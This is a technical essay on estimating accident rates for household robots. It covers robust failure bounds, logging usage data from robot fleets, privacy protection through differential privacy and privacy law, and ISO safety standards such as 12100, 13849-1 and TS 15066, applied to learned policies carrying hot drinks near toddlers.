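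When one policy seems to do better than another in every situation, Lee and colleagues' differential stress testing can look for exceptions. It runs two systems side by side in simulation and searches for the most likely events that make one fail and not the other. They used it to compare TCAS with its intended replacement, ACAS X. One reliable exception refutes the claim that a policy is always better, but finding none after a long search supports the claim only weakly.

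When the ranking of policies does depend on the distribution, a developer can choose the policy that does least badly if the frequencies turn out wrong. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives a numerical example in which a test plan that is optimal for one mix of uses does much worse under another, while a plan chosen to work across mixes performs acceptably under all of them. With the two hob policies, choosing B leads to about 2.5 extra spills per 10,000 episodes for the careful cook, while choosing A leads to about 73 for the household that leaves the handle out half the time.

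### Whether such bounds can guide design

An engineer might reasonably object that a bound ninety times higher than the estimate is useless. The bound also falls little when the policy improves. If the developer made the mug policy ten times safer under the base distribution, the worst case at a radius of 0.01 would fall only from 2.9 to 1.9 in 1,000. For a single kind of failure, the Kullback–Leibler worst case depends only on the base rate, so it ranks policies in the same order as the base rate does and adds no information for choosing between designs.

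This last criticism applies less to other measures. The Wasserstein worst case also depends on how close ordinary situations lie to a failure, so a policy whose failures are scattered among everyday mug positions does worse than one that fails only past 8 cm, even if their base rates are equal. Namkoong and colleagues use graded losses, so their stability measure depends on the size of losses as well as their frequency. In one example, two models of healthcare use were about equally accurate on data from their training year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. Across their experiments, the designs that the stability measure favoured kept performing well under changed conditions. They also prove that stability against large losses takes much more data to estimate, which is a problem for rare household accidents.

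Allowing fewer distributions also tightens the bound. Birrell and colleagues explain that the Kullback–Leibler divergence limits only the average of the log ratio between two distributions, so a rare situation can become ninety times as common while the divergence barely increases. They use Rényi divergences, which also limit the extremes of that ratio. If the tester allows only distributions whose Rényi divergences are no larger than those of the normal curve with a spread of 2.2 cm, their inequality bounds the failure rate at about 25 in 100,000. The bound for the Kullback–Leibler set is 285 in 100,000, although its limit of 0.01 is nearly the same as that curve's Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) similarly argues that a decision maker who knows an event is rare can leave out distributions in which it is common, and so make less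 conservative plans. But a tester who assumes that crowded worktops are rare because few appear in the recordings is relying on the same recordings that made the bound necessary.

Birrell and colleagues describe each ambiguity set as a stress test of the model. A loose result is easier to accept as a stress test because it still shows how much of a claimed failure rate depends on assumptions about the tail of the distribution, and it can show which assumption to check. For the mug, the ninetyfold worst case requires about 1 mug in 350 to stand more than 8 cm to the right of its usual spot. A researcher who checked one mug in each of about 1,050 randomly chosen homes and found none that far to the right could rule this out at 95% confidence.

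## Collecting data from robots already in homes

Tens of millions of homes already have a robot with sensors, so manufacturers might be able to check the mugs in 1,050 of those homes without sending anyone.

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before. The federation, an industry body, takes this from a sample of suppliers and does not scale it up to the whole industry. The market-research firm IDC tracks household cleaning robots by quarter, and 中金在线's *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026) gives its latest shipment figures:

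| Robot | Shipped, April–June 2026 | What its sensors can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums | 7,885,000 | Floors, room layouts, people's feet |
| Pool cleaners | 1,533,000 | The pool |
| Mowers | 939,000 | The lawn and whoever is on it |
| Window cleaners | 847,000 | The glass |

In the earlier example, none of the 500 recorded mug placements was on the floor, so the estimated frequency of floor placements depended on a smoothing constant. A few thousand vacuums with cameras could count mugs on the floor, and that count could replace the constant, but their cameras cannot view the hob.

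Few robots can observe the distribution of household scenes. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X plans its first US deliveries for 2026, but cautions that a plan is not evidence of widespread use. Its rival Figure has built 1,000 humanoids, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, but does not disclose how many work outside its own research and its commercial customers. In September 2026 Figure announced that its robots had completed 56% of trials in which they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own figures and that consumers cannot yet buy the robot.

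### What the makers record

According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X's robot NEO will start with basic skills, and 1X has blocked cooking altogether. For a chore the robot can't do, the owner can book a session in "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot with a VR headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in its head. The owner has to give the employee access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring people leaves letters on the table visible, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

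1X also uses the sessions to train its model. The company says NEO works without data sharing, but its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has described a kind of social contract in which buyers in 2026 expect to contribute data from their homes.

Figure says its robots had no direct human help in the 30 homes. It trains them partly on video of people, and its *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 residential units. Robot vacuums don't need remote operators, but some makers collect pictures from them. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2024 that the privacy policy of Ecovacs, a large Chinese maker, let the company collect maps, photos, videos and voice recordings from owners who had joined its product-improvement programme.

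The makers gather these recordings to train their robots, and that affects which moments they keep. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich says that when the autonomous policy fails, an operator steps in, and the recording goes to the top of the company's "data pyramid". Such a collection has plenty of difficult situations, but a tester also needs to know how many uneventful hours passed between them.

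### A log that would give frequencies

A log that could supply a base distribution would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Scene at the start of each task | One pan on the hob, handle over the edge | The probabilities p(x) |
| Scene at random times | The same details, three times a day | Detecting tidying before tasks |
| Every request, with refusals | "Wipe the hob", 18:40, refused | The mix of tasks people want |
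| Near misses and harms | Gripper passed 1 cm from a hand | Evidence on rare failures |
| Takeovers | Remote expert took control after 40 seconds | Separating the policy's behaviour from a person's |
| Hours of exposure | 1.6 hours moving, 0.3 with someone in reach | Denominators |
| Policy version and the chance of keeping the entry | Version 3, one episode in ten kept | Reweighting |
| Home | Random code, flat, two adults, first month | Household-level rates |

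Robots must be able to record "could not tell" for every detail, because a robot that records each hidden handle as turned inward will make protruding handles look rarer than they are.

Near misses are the hardest entry to define. A distance threshold is simple, but it misses a robot hesitating over a full saucepan. The monitors in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) could help, because they flag a coming failure without training on examples of failure. One checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with each other, and another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. The log also needs the distance threshold, because a robot moving smoothly into somebody's hand would not look erratic.

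The tester can replace a guessed frequency gradually as entries arrive. Suppose the guess is that a pan handle sticks out, with nobody reaching across, in 5% of requests to wipe the hob, and the tester gives this guess the weight of 20 logged requests. The logs then show 12%, with 50 requests from each home. Because requests from one home resemble each other, the tester counts them at their effective number, using a within-home correlation of 0.1:

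$$\hat p = \frac{20\times 0.05 + N_{\text{eff}}\times 0.12}{20 + N_{\text{eff}}}$$

| Homes | Requests | Effective number | Estimated share | Weight left on the guess | Spills per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 200 | 34 | 9.4% | 37% | 12.3 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 339 | 11.6% | 6% | 14.5 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 3,390 | 12.0% | 0.6% | 14.8 |

The last column uses the conditional failure rates from the original pan example and keeps the guess that a person reaches across in 1 in 1,000 requests. That guess takes longer to replace. Suppose it has the weight of 1,000 requests, and the robots in the 40 homes record five reaches in 2,000 requests, two and a half times as many as expected. Counted the same way, those requests raise the estimate only to about 1.4 in 1,000, because the guess still has three quarters of the weight.

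A large fleet could also count failures directly. The fleet of 10,000 homes in the earlier example, with about 20 failures a day, would log 100 in five days if the robots detected every one. But the maker also wants to judge the next version of the policy before it reaches any home. To do that, it can simulate the logged situations, run the new policy in them and weight the results by the logged frequencies.

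### What a fleet leaves out

People who pay $20,000 for a robot that still needs a remote expert are unusual. Makers can reweight their data by dwelling and household size, as with recorded homes, but this corrects only for characteristics that a census covers. They also know when each owner bought the robot, which can help them predict how later buyers will differ. If handles stick out in 6% of requests from the first year's buyers, 8% from the second year's and 10% from the third year's, the next buyers will probably be even less careful. To learn about households that would never buy a robot, a maker could lend robots to randomly chosen households, though some would refuse.

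Owners clear the floor before a vacuum starts, and may clear the worktop for a robot with arms. This doesn't bias the estimate while the habit lasts, since the base distribution should describe the scene at the start of a task. The estimate becomes outdated when they stop, and the Atlanta families who tried a Roomba had mostly lost interest in watching it within six months. Suppose a worktop has 14 items on it at random times, but 5 at the start of tasks in the first month and 11 in the sixth. Frequencies from the first month would describe a much emptier kitchen than the one the robot later works in. Researchers can detect the change by comparing the months, but they can't learn from the logs how the family would behave without a camera in the room.

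Refusals can distort the frequencies more than either of these. Suppose the robot accepts 70 of 100 requests to wipe the hob, and a handle sticks out in 3 of those 70. A handle also sticks out in 24 of the 30 requests it refuses. Handles then stick out in 4.3% of accepted requests but 27% of all requests, so a new version that refused nothing would meet them about six times as often as in the old episodes. Logging the scene at each refusal fixes this. The maker can also run the new policy without letting it control the robot while a remote expert does the job, and record the movements the policy would have made. But owners soon stop asking for chores the robot always refuses, so the logs miss those requests. Asking owners each month which chores they did themselves would recover some of them.

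A robot's policy also affects which situations the robot meets. If the policy turns every pan handle inward after wiping, its log will contain few protruding handles, and a new policy that leaves pans alone would meet more of them. To allow for this, the maker can vary the robot's behaviour slightly at random, log the probability of each choice, and weight each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make the same choices. Suppose that when someone steps up to the worktop, the old policy waits 95% of the time and otherwise carries on slowly, while the new one would carry on half the time. An episode with one such moment gets a weight of 10 if the robot carried on and about 0.53 if it waited. With five such moments in each episode, the effective sample size falls to about 1/4,000 of the number of episodes. Reweighting cannot evaluate actions the old policy never takes,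 and no maker should move an arm towards a child at random to gather that data. Evidence about such actions has to come from simulation and dummies, then from a cautious release to a few homes.

### The Roomba pictures

In 2020, iRobot, which makes the Roomba, was collecting pictures inside homes to train its vacuums to recognise objects. It sent them to the data-labelling company Scale AI, whose workers in Venezuela posted some in closed social-media groups. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and reported the case in December 2022. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor.

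iRobot said that the pictures came from modified development robots, never sold to consumers. The people who had them were employees and paid testers, who had signed agreements, and each robot had a sticker saying that it was recording. iRobot also said that it would stop working with the service provider responsible for the leak. In January 2023 the magazine reported that testers felt misled, because they had not understood that people outside the company would look at the pictures.

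The leaked pictures therefore came from people who had agreed to take part, and they leaked while workers were labelling them. A household log also needs labelling, since a person or a program has to turn a picture of a hob into a label such as "handle over the edge".

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any recording that someone could link to a person. The maker needs a legal basis such as consent, may collect no more than its purpose requires, and would normally have to formally assess the risks before filming homes on a large scale. Recordings that reveal someone's health need stricter grounds, usually explicit consent. Visitors and children have rights too, even if only the buyer agreed to the terms. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous statistics, so makers have a good reason to send counts instead of pictures.

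The United States has no general federal privacy law. It relies on state laws, a federal law on children's online data, and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2023 the commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

### Why privacy protection costs most in the tail

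Removing names from the data does not make an unusual home anonymous. A neighbour would recognise a kitchen with a stairlift, three parrots and a pan on a camping stove, and kitchens like this are the ones needed for testing rare failures.

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical protection for published counts. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely whether or not any particular home took part. A parameter ε sets how close "almost" is: removing one home can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105. Each home changes a count of homes by at most one, so noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak with exponential tails on both sides, gives this protection if its scale is 1/ε. Its standard deviation is

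$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.414}{0.1} \approx 14$$

The noise is equally large for every count. If 500 homes out of 10,000 have a certain situation, an error of 14 hardly matters. If only 3 homes have it, there is a 37% chance that the published count will be zero or negative, and if no home has it, there is the same chance that the count will be 3 or more.

A bigger fleet makes the estimates more precise. Estimating the share of a situation that occurs in 3 homes out of 10,000, with a standard error of 20%, takes about 83,000 randomly chosen homes without noise and 281,000 with it. The maker could also set ε to 1, which would cut the noise to 1.4 homes but let one home's participation change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7.

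A household log also contains many counts. If one home can appear in 100 of them and the whole set has to stay within ε = 0.1, the simplest method gives each count an ε of 0.001, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 1,400 homes. Better accounting reduces this, but not to the 14 homes for a single count at ε = 0.1. Many publishers instead withhold any count below 10, which removes the count of three homes.

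### Counting on the robot, training on the robot, or paying volunteers

| Method | What leaves the home | Problem with rare situations |
|---|---|---|
| On-device statistics | Counts for a fixed list of situations | A situation missing from the list is never counted |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | The model does not contain frequencies |
| Paid panel | Full recordings | Too few homes |

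With on-device statistics, the robot classifies each scene itself and deletes the picture. If each robot also randomises its answer before sending it to the company, the standard deviation of a count across 10,000 homes at ε = 0.1 is about 1,000 homes, compared with 14 if noise is added only to the total. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the company only the total, avoids most of this loss of accuracy.

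In federated learning, each robot trains a copy of a shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model, which the company averages. This works well for training a detector for handles or hands, which every other method here needs. The changes can still reveal something about the recordings, so they may need added noise too. Averaging also reduces the influence of the few unusual homes.

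Of these methods, only a panel of paid volunteers lets researchers find situations nobody had listed. But a panel of 300 homes has a 91% chance of missing a situation present in 3 homes out of 10,000. A maker could combine the methods, using the panel to write the list and measure how often the detector is wrong, then using the fleet to count how often each situation occurs. The Roomba testers were a panel of this kind, so the recordings should be kept where labellers cannot copy them.

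### Pooling data across makers

박 (2026), in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, reports that Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova together shipped 75% of robot vacuums in the second quarter of 2026. An agreement between these five companies would therefore cover most new vacuums, but one company may be enough. Mitchell (2026), in *Dreame tops global robot vacuum rankings in Q1 2026*, puts Dreame's total shipments above 11 million. Fewer than 3% of those would be enough for the 281,000 homes, provided that their owners agreed and were reasonably typical.

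Pooling data makes more sense for robots with arms. If ten makers each had 1,000 of them in homes, any given maker would have a 74% chance of having no record of a situation found in 3 homes out of 10,000, while the pooled log would contain about three examples. A shared base distribution would also stop each maker from choosing frequencies that make its own robot look good, and buyers could compare the resulting failure rates.

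Makers have reasons not to pool their logs. IDC expects household robots to differ less in hardware and more in software and accumulated data, so a company that shares its log gives rivals something it paid for, and the smallest rivals gain most. Pooling also gives more parties access to sensitive data, and competition law may limit what rivals can exchange. The logs may be hard to combine, because robots with different speeds and sensors provoke different reactions and use different definitions of a near miss. A home with two makers' robots would be counted twice unless someone matched the records, which would weaken privacy.

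The makers could share counts of scenes and requests while keeping pictures, near misses and takeovers to themselves. Counts of protruding handles, for example, describe kitchens and reveal little about how good a robot is. Regulators could also require reports, as American regulators have for crashes of automated cars since 2021. In the European Union, owners don't have to wait for makers or regulators. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives them the right to the data their connected products generate and to have the maker send it to someone else, such as a research institute. Makers can invoke trade secrets in some cases, and the owners who bother would probably still be mostly enthusiasts.

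## Assessing risk under safety standards without usage statistics

Companies already sell household robots without any such logs. To show that a robot is safe enough, its maker carries out a risk assessment, which doesn't require writing down a base distribution. Engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, rate each using a few broad classes, and change the robot until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

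### From intended use to residual risk

ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the procedure for machines in general. For a household robot it runs roughly like this:

1. Set the limits of the robot: what it is for, who will be near it and where it will work. This includes misuse that the maker can foresee, such as a child hanging from the arm.
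2. List the hazards, such as crushing, hot surfaces or falling objects.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard from the severity of the harm and its likelihood. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still avoid the harm.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If it is not, reduce it in a fixed order. Change the design first, then add guards or protective functions, and leave only the rest to warnings and instructions.
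6. Check whether the changes have created new hazards, and repeat until the residual risk is acceptable.

1X reduced risk at step 1 by blocking cooking on its NEO robot, which shortened the hazard list. At step 3, engineers can use accident records for similar machines, but hardly any exist for home robots with arms, so they rely on their own judgement.

ISO 13482 applies this procedure to robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry things. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots in both homes and workplaces. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people, treats wearable robots in more detail, and adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and the use of lifts. For most hazards, such as collisions or instability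 while carrying a load, the draft follows the order in step 5 and adds a way of checking the result. It excludes mowers and cleaning robots that have their own standards, but it would cover a robot that both vacuums and fetches drinks.

In June 2026, ISO's status page still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval, so the published text may differ from the 2024 draft. In a footnote to that draft, the drafters tell readers to consider whether the figures in some older standards suit elderly people and children. One of those standards covers how quickly people approach a machine, which determines how early the machine has to stop.

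### A hot drink and a two-year-old

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm carries tea from the kitchen to the living room in a home with a two-year-old. Foreseeable misuse includes the child pulling on the arm and a parent handing the robot an overfull mug. The hazard is hot liquid, the dangerous event is the mug tipping, and the harm is a scald.

Engineers can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe, to decide how reliable the protection has to be. The graph is a decision tree with three questions. Would the injury normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly, or often and for long periods? Can a person avoid the harm? The answers lead to a required performance level, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding).

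| Severity and exposure | Harm can be avoided | Harm can hardly be avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

Hot tea can scar a toddler for life, so the injury is serious, and a two-year-old can hardly avoid a spill. Exposure is harder to classify. The guidance in ISO 13849-1 allows the lower class if exposure totals no more than a twentieth of the operating time and happens no more than once every 15 minutes. A robot that works two hours a day and carries four drinks, for two minutes each, spends 6.7% of its time carrying them. If the child is in the room for half of that, exposure is 3.3% and the required performance level is d. If the child is always there, the level is e. The class changes when the child is present for more than three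 quarters of the carrying time, so the maker only needs to know whether children in typical families are present for more or less than that.

Another engineer might assume that a parent is always close enough to pull the child away. The harm then counts as avoidable, and the level drops to c or d. ISO 13849-1 also lets engineers lower the level by one step if they can justify that the dangerous event is unlikely. For a learned policy, that justification would need an estimate of how often it tips mugs in real homes, and nobody has one.

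The broad classes make the required level less sensitive to uncertainty. In the earlier estimate of toddler injuries, the guesses for the time a toddler spends within the robot's reach ran from 0.1% to 5% of operating hours. That whole range falls into the lower exposure class, as long as the child comes close no more than once every 15 minutes. The required level is therefore the same across the range, although the estimated number of injuries varied fiftyfold. But this also means that two homes with a fiftyfold difference in exposure get the same protection.

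### What the failures per hour count

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below applies the upper end of each range to 10,000 homes in which the robot works two hours a day, or 7.3 million hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Most failures a year in 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 730 |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 73 |
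| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 22 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.3 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.73 |

These are failures of a safety function, such as "stop when a person comes within a metre". A relay might stick, or a sensor might break without the robot detecting it. Engineers calculate the failure rate from reliability data for the components, how many of them are duplicated, and how well the system detects its own faults. Component makers can test relays by the thousand, so this part of the risk assessment uses measured frequencies.

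A learned policy can spill tea even when every component works. If it tips the mug once in 10,000 carries, a fleet serving four drinks a day in 10,000 homes would make 14.6 million carries and 1,460 spills a year, or 2 spills per 10,000 operating hours. That is twice the highest rate allowed at level a, the least demanding level. The robot's stop function could still be rated at level d, because that rating is calculated from failures of the stop function, not from how well the policy carries mugs.

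The stop function can also miss a child when nothing has broken, for instance because the child is under a blanket and the camera software doesn't recognise the shape. Car engineers treat this as a separate problem, the "safety of the intended functionality", which has its own standard, ISO 21448. They look for scenarios that the system handles badly and then have to judge how often these occur. For a home, that judgement requires the missing base distribution.

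A working stop function may still not prevent the harm. A mug 8 cm across and filled to 1 cm below the rim spills when it decelerates at more than about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, even without sloshing. A robot carrying it at half a metre per second needs at least 5 cm to stop without a spill. If the robot stops within 2 cm, tea spills towards the person it stopped for.

### Limiting the harm in every situation

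A maker can also make the frequencies matter less by limiting what the robot can do. Whatever the base distribution, the rate of serious injuries can't exceed the highest rate in any single situation. This bound can be useful because the worst injury depends partly on the robot's force and speed and on the temperature of what it carries, all of which the maker controls. A similar bound on spills is useless because the highest rate is nearly always 100%.

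ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, gives force limits for different parts of the body. When the robot presses a person against something, the limit is 140 N for the hand or the chest and 65 N for the face. For a brief impact, the limits for the hand and chest double, but the specification allows no such increase for the face. According to The Robot Report, the revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now includes the specification.

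The specification also gives a formula that turns a force limit into a speed limit, by treating the body part as a spring:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}$$

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R is the effective mass of the moving arm and its load, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. The specification uses a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg for the chest. With an arm of 7 kg and a limit of 280 N, the highest permitted speed is about 0.73 metres per second. This speed limit is the same in any kitchen, however often people reach past the arm.

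The pain thresholds behind the pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults. A toddler's chest is lighter than an adult's, so the formula would permit a higher speed, but it probably tolerates less force, and halving the force limit halves the permitted speed. A toddler's head is also at about worktop height, where the arm does most of its work, and the limits are strictest for the head.

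These limits apply to contact with the robot itself, but much of the danger in a home comes from the objects the robot handles. For example, a pan that weighs 2 kg with its contents, has a radius of 10 cm, and has a handle extending 20 cm beyond its edge will tip over if the end of the handle is pressed down with about 10 N. That is a fourteenth of the force allowed on a person's hand, so an arm well within the limit could still spill the pan's contents on a child.

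For hot liquids, the maker has to limit the temperature or the amount that can escape. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at 60°C can cause third-degree burns in most adults in six seconds, and that at 49°C it takes about five minutes. Children burn faster. A robot that refused to lift any drink above 49°C would make a serious scald from a spill unlikely in any scene, but few people would use it for tea, because a fresh mug might take 40 minutes to cool that far. A closed cup that lets out only a sip at a time is a better compromise, though the robot would have to check that the lid is closed.

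In one kind of test under IEC 60335-2-107, the standard for robotic mowers, the tester drives the mower at a rigid probe shaped like a foot, including a child-sized one, and the blades must not strike it. Like the tests with hedgehog dummies, this one doesn't require knowing how often a child stands on the lawn. But it covers only the shapes and poses that the standard specifies. A probe that represents a standing child would provide little evidence about the risk to infants like the two in Austria, one with an injured hand and the other apparently crawling.

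### Test pieces for a public park

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes three robots assessed between 2023 and 2025: one that recommends books in a library, one that picks up litter in a park, and one that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. No suitable standard existed, so the team, which included people from the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety (IFA) and the product certifier TÜV SÜD, had to decide what to test. The paper points out that industrial safety standards assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. Those standards also ignore most indirect harms, such as a litter robot collecting somebody's medical supplies or knocking over a charcoal grill.

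For the park robot, the panel built its own test pieces and covered most of them in dark cloth or denim:

| Test piece | Stands for |
|---|---|
| Narrow cylinder on a tapered base, 1 metre high | A standing five-year-old |
| Cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm wide | A squatting five-year-old |
| Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm thick | A hiking pole that someone is leaning on |
| Chrome pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm thick | The leg of a charcoal grill |

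The robot's camera usually detected the pieces but missed the grill leg at least once. This didn't count against the robot's safety function, which relied on a bumper rather than the camera. The panel then drove the robot at 0.3 metres per second into devices that compress like human tissue and measured the force. The same robot exceeded the acceptable force when a person steered it remotely, because it drove faster in that mode. This matters for household robots like NEO, whose owners can hand control to a remote operator, because a limit protects people only if it applies in every mode of operation.

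The sweeping robot passed tests involving a standard black cylinder, an emergency stop button and the edge of a staircase. The library robot never moved from its charger, so the panel saw little to test. After the trials in controlled areas, the panel took the robots into public places and ended the safety tests because the robots had not changed. This is reasonable for a bumper, but for a camera and a learned policy, a change of scene can matter as much as a change of software.

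One observation in the paper shows how a list of hazards can miss one. While rating the park robot's interaction with people, the panel noticed that it sometimes turned so sharply that anyone nearby had to move away quickly, and recorded this under interaction quality. A collision test with the robot driving straight ahead would not measure the risk from such a turn.

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that both the panel and the robots' operators struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacles. They recommend a shared procedure instead of a fixed set of tests. Each project would describe its use in a common format, justify each measure and document what it leaves out. A good result elsewhere could never compensate for a safety failure. A buyer of a kitchen robot could at least see from such a document whether anyone had considered the protruding pan handle.

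### The European Machinery Regulation

According to NSAI (2025), the Irish standards body, ISO's robot standards become European standards and are harmonised with the European Union's machinery law where applicable. A maker that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 will replace the current law, a 2006 directive, on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still have to assess risks in much the same way, but if a machine can change its behaviour after sale, the assessment must include the hazards this may foreseeably create. An independent body must assess any product with a safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving.

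The independent check depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. A maker that uses a neural network to spot children and stop the arm would need the check. A maker that uses the network only to carry tea, and leaves the stopping to a conventional bumper, may not need it, although the network then controls how close the tea comes to a child. The regulation also excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and some makers may argue that a chore robot is such an appliance. The draft ISO 13482 has an annex relating its clauses to the regulation, so at least some service robots are evidently expected to fall under it.

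### How well this suits a learned policy

The procedure's main advantage is that a small company can complete it before selling any robots. It also gives engineers a specific requirement, such as "level d for the stop function", whereas the earlier estimate of toddler injuries was too wide to guide the design. Limits on force and temperature protect people even in homes that nobody has recorded.

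The procedure's weaknesses come from the judgements it depends on. For the hot drink, reasonable engineers could choose level c or level e, and the highest permitted failure rate at c is 30 times that at e. Only data from many robots carrying hot drinks would show which choice was right. There is also no fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable residual risk, so a maker under pressure to ship can move a hazard into a lower class by plausibly claiming that parents will supervise.

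A learned policy makes the hazard list unreliable. An engineer can go through a welding robot's movements because someone programmed them. A household robot that follows spoken requests has no fixed list of tasks, so its maker can't examine every movement it might make. For example, it could stay within every speed and force limit while putting a packet of painkillers on a low shelf where a child could reach it. An updated policy may also behave differently in scenes the engineers had already checked, so they would need to repeat at least part of the assessment after each update.

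Engineers usually treat the learned policy as untrusted and surround it with simpler parts that they can analyse, such as a force limiter or a stop function with a known failure rate. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, describes arrangements of this kind. They work for hazards that a sensor can detect by measuring speed, force or distance, but a force limiter would not prevent the hazard in the painkiller example. For hazards like that one, the maker can forbid the task or test the policy, and a useful test again needs some idea of which scenes matter.

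Standards committees are also working on robots for which stopping is dangerous. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, describes a planned standard for industrial robots that fall over when they lose power, including humanoids. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, ISO 25785-1, and hope to publish it around May 2028. It will not cover homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, recognises that people of any age or ability may be around service robots.

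Researchers have given the committees little help. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer deal with standards. Sárosi also found that key safety standards have not kept pace with the technology.

Franklin argues that standards matter, even though they are not laws, because customers and regulators ask for certification. She also mentions a new ISO working group on datasets for humanoid robots, which she expects to start discussions on data criteria for safe and reliable AI. If the group required every dataset to state how its makers chose the homes and when they recorded in them, engineers could begin to replace some guesses in their risk assessments with counts.
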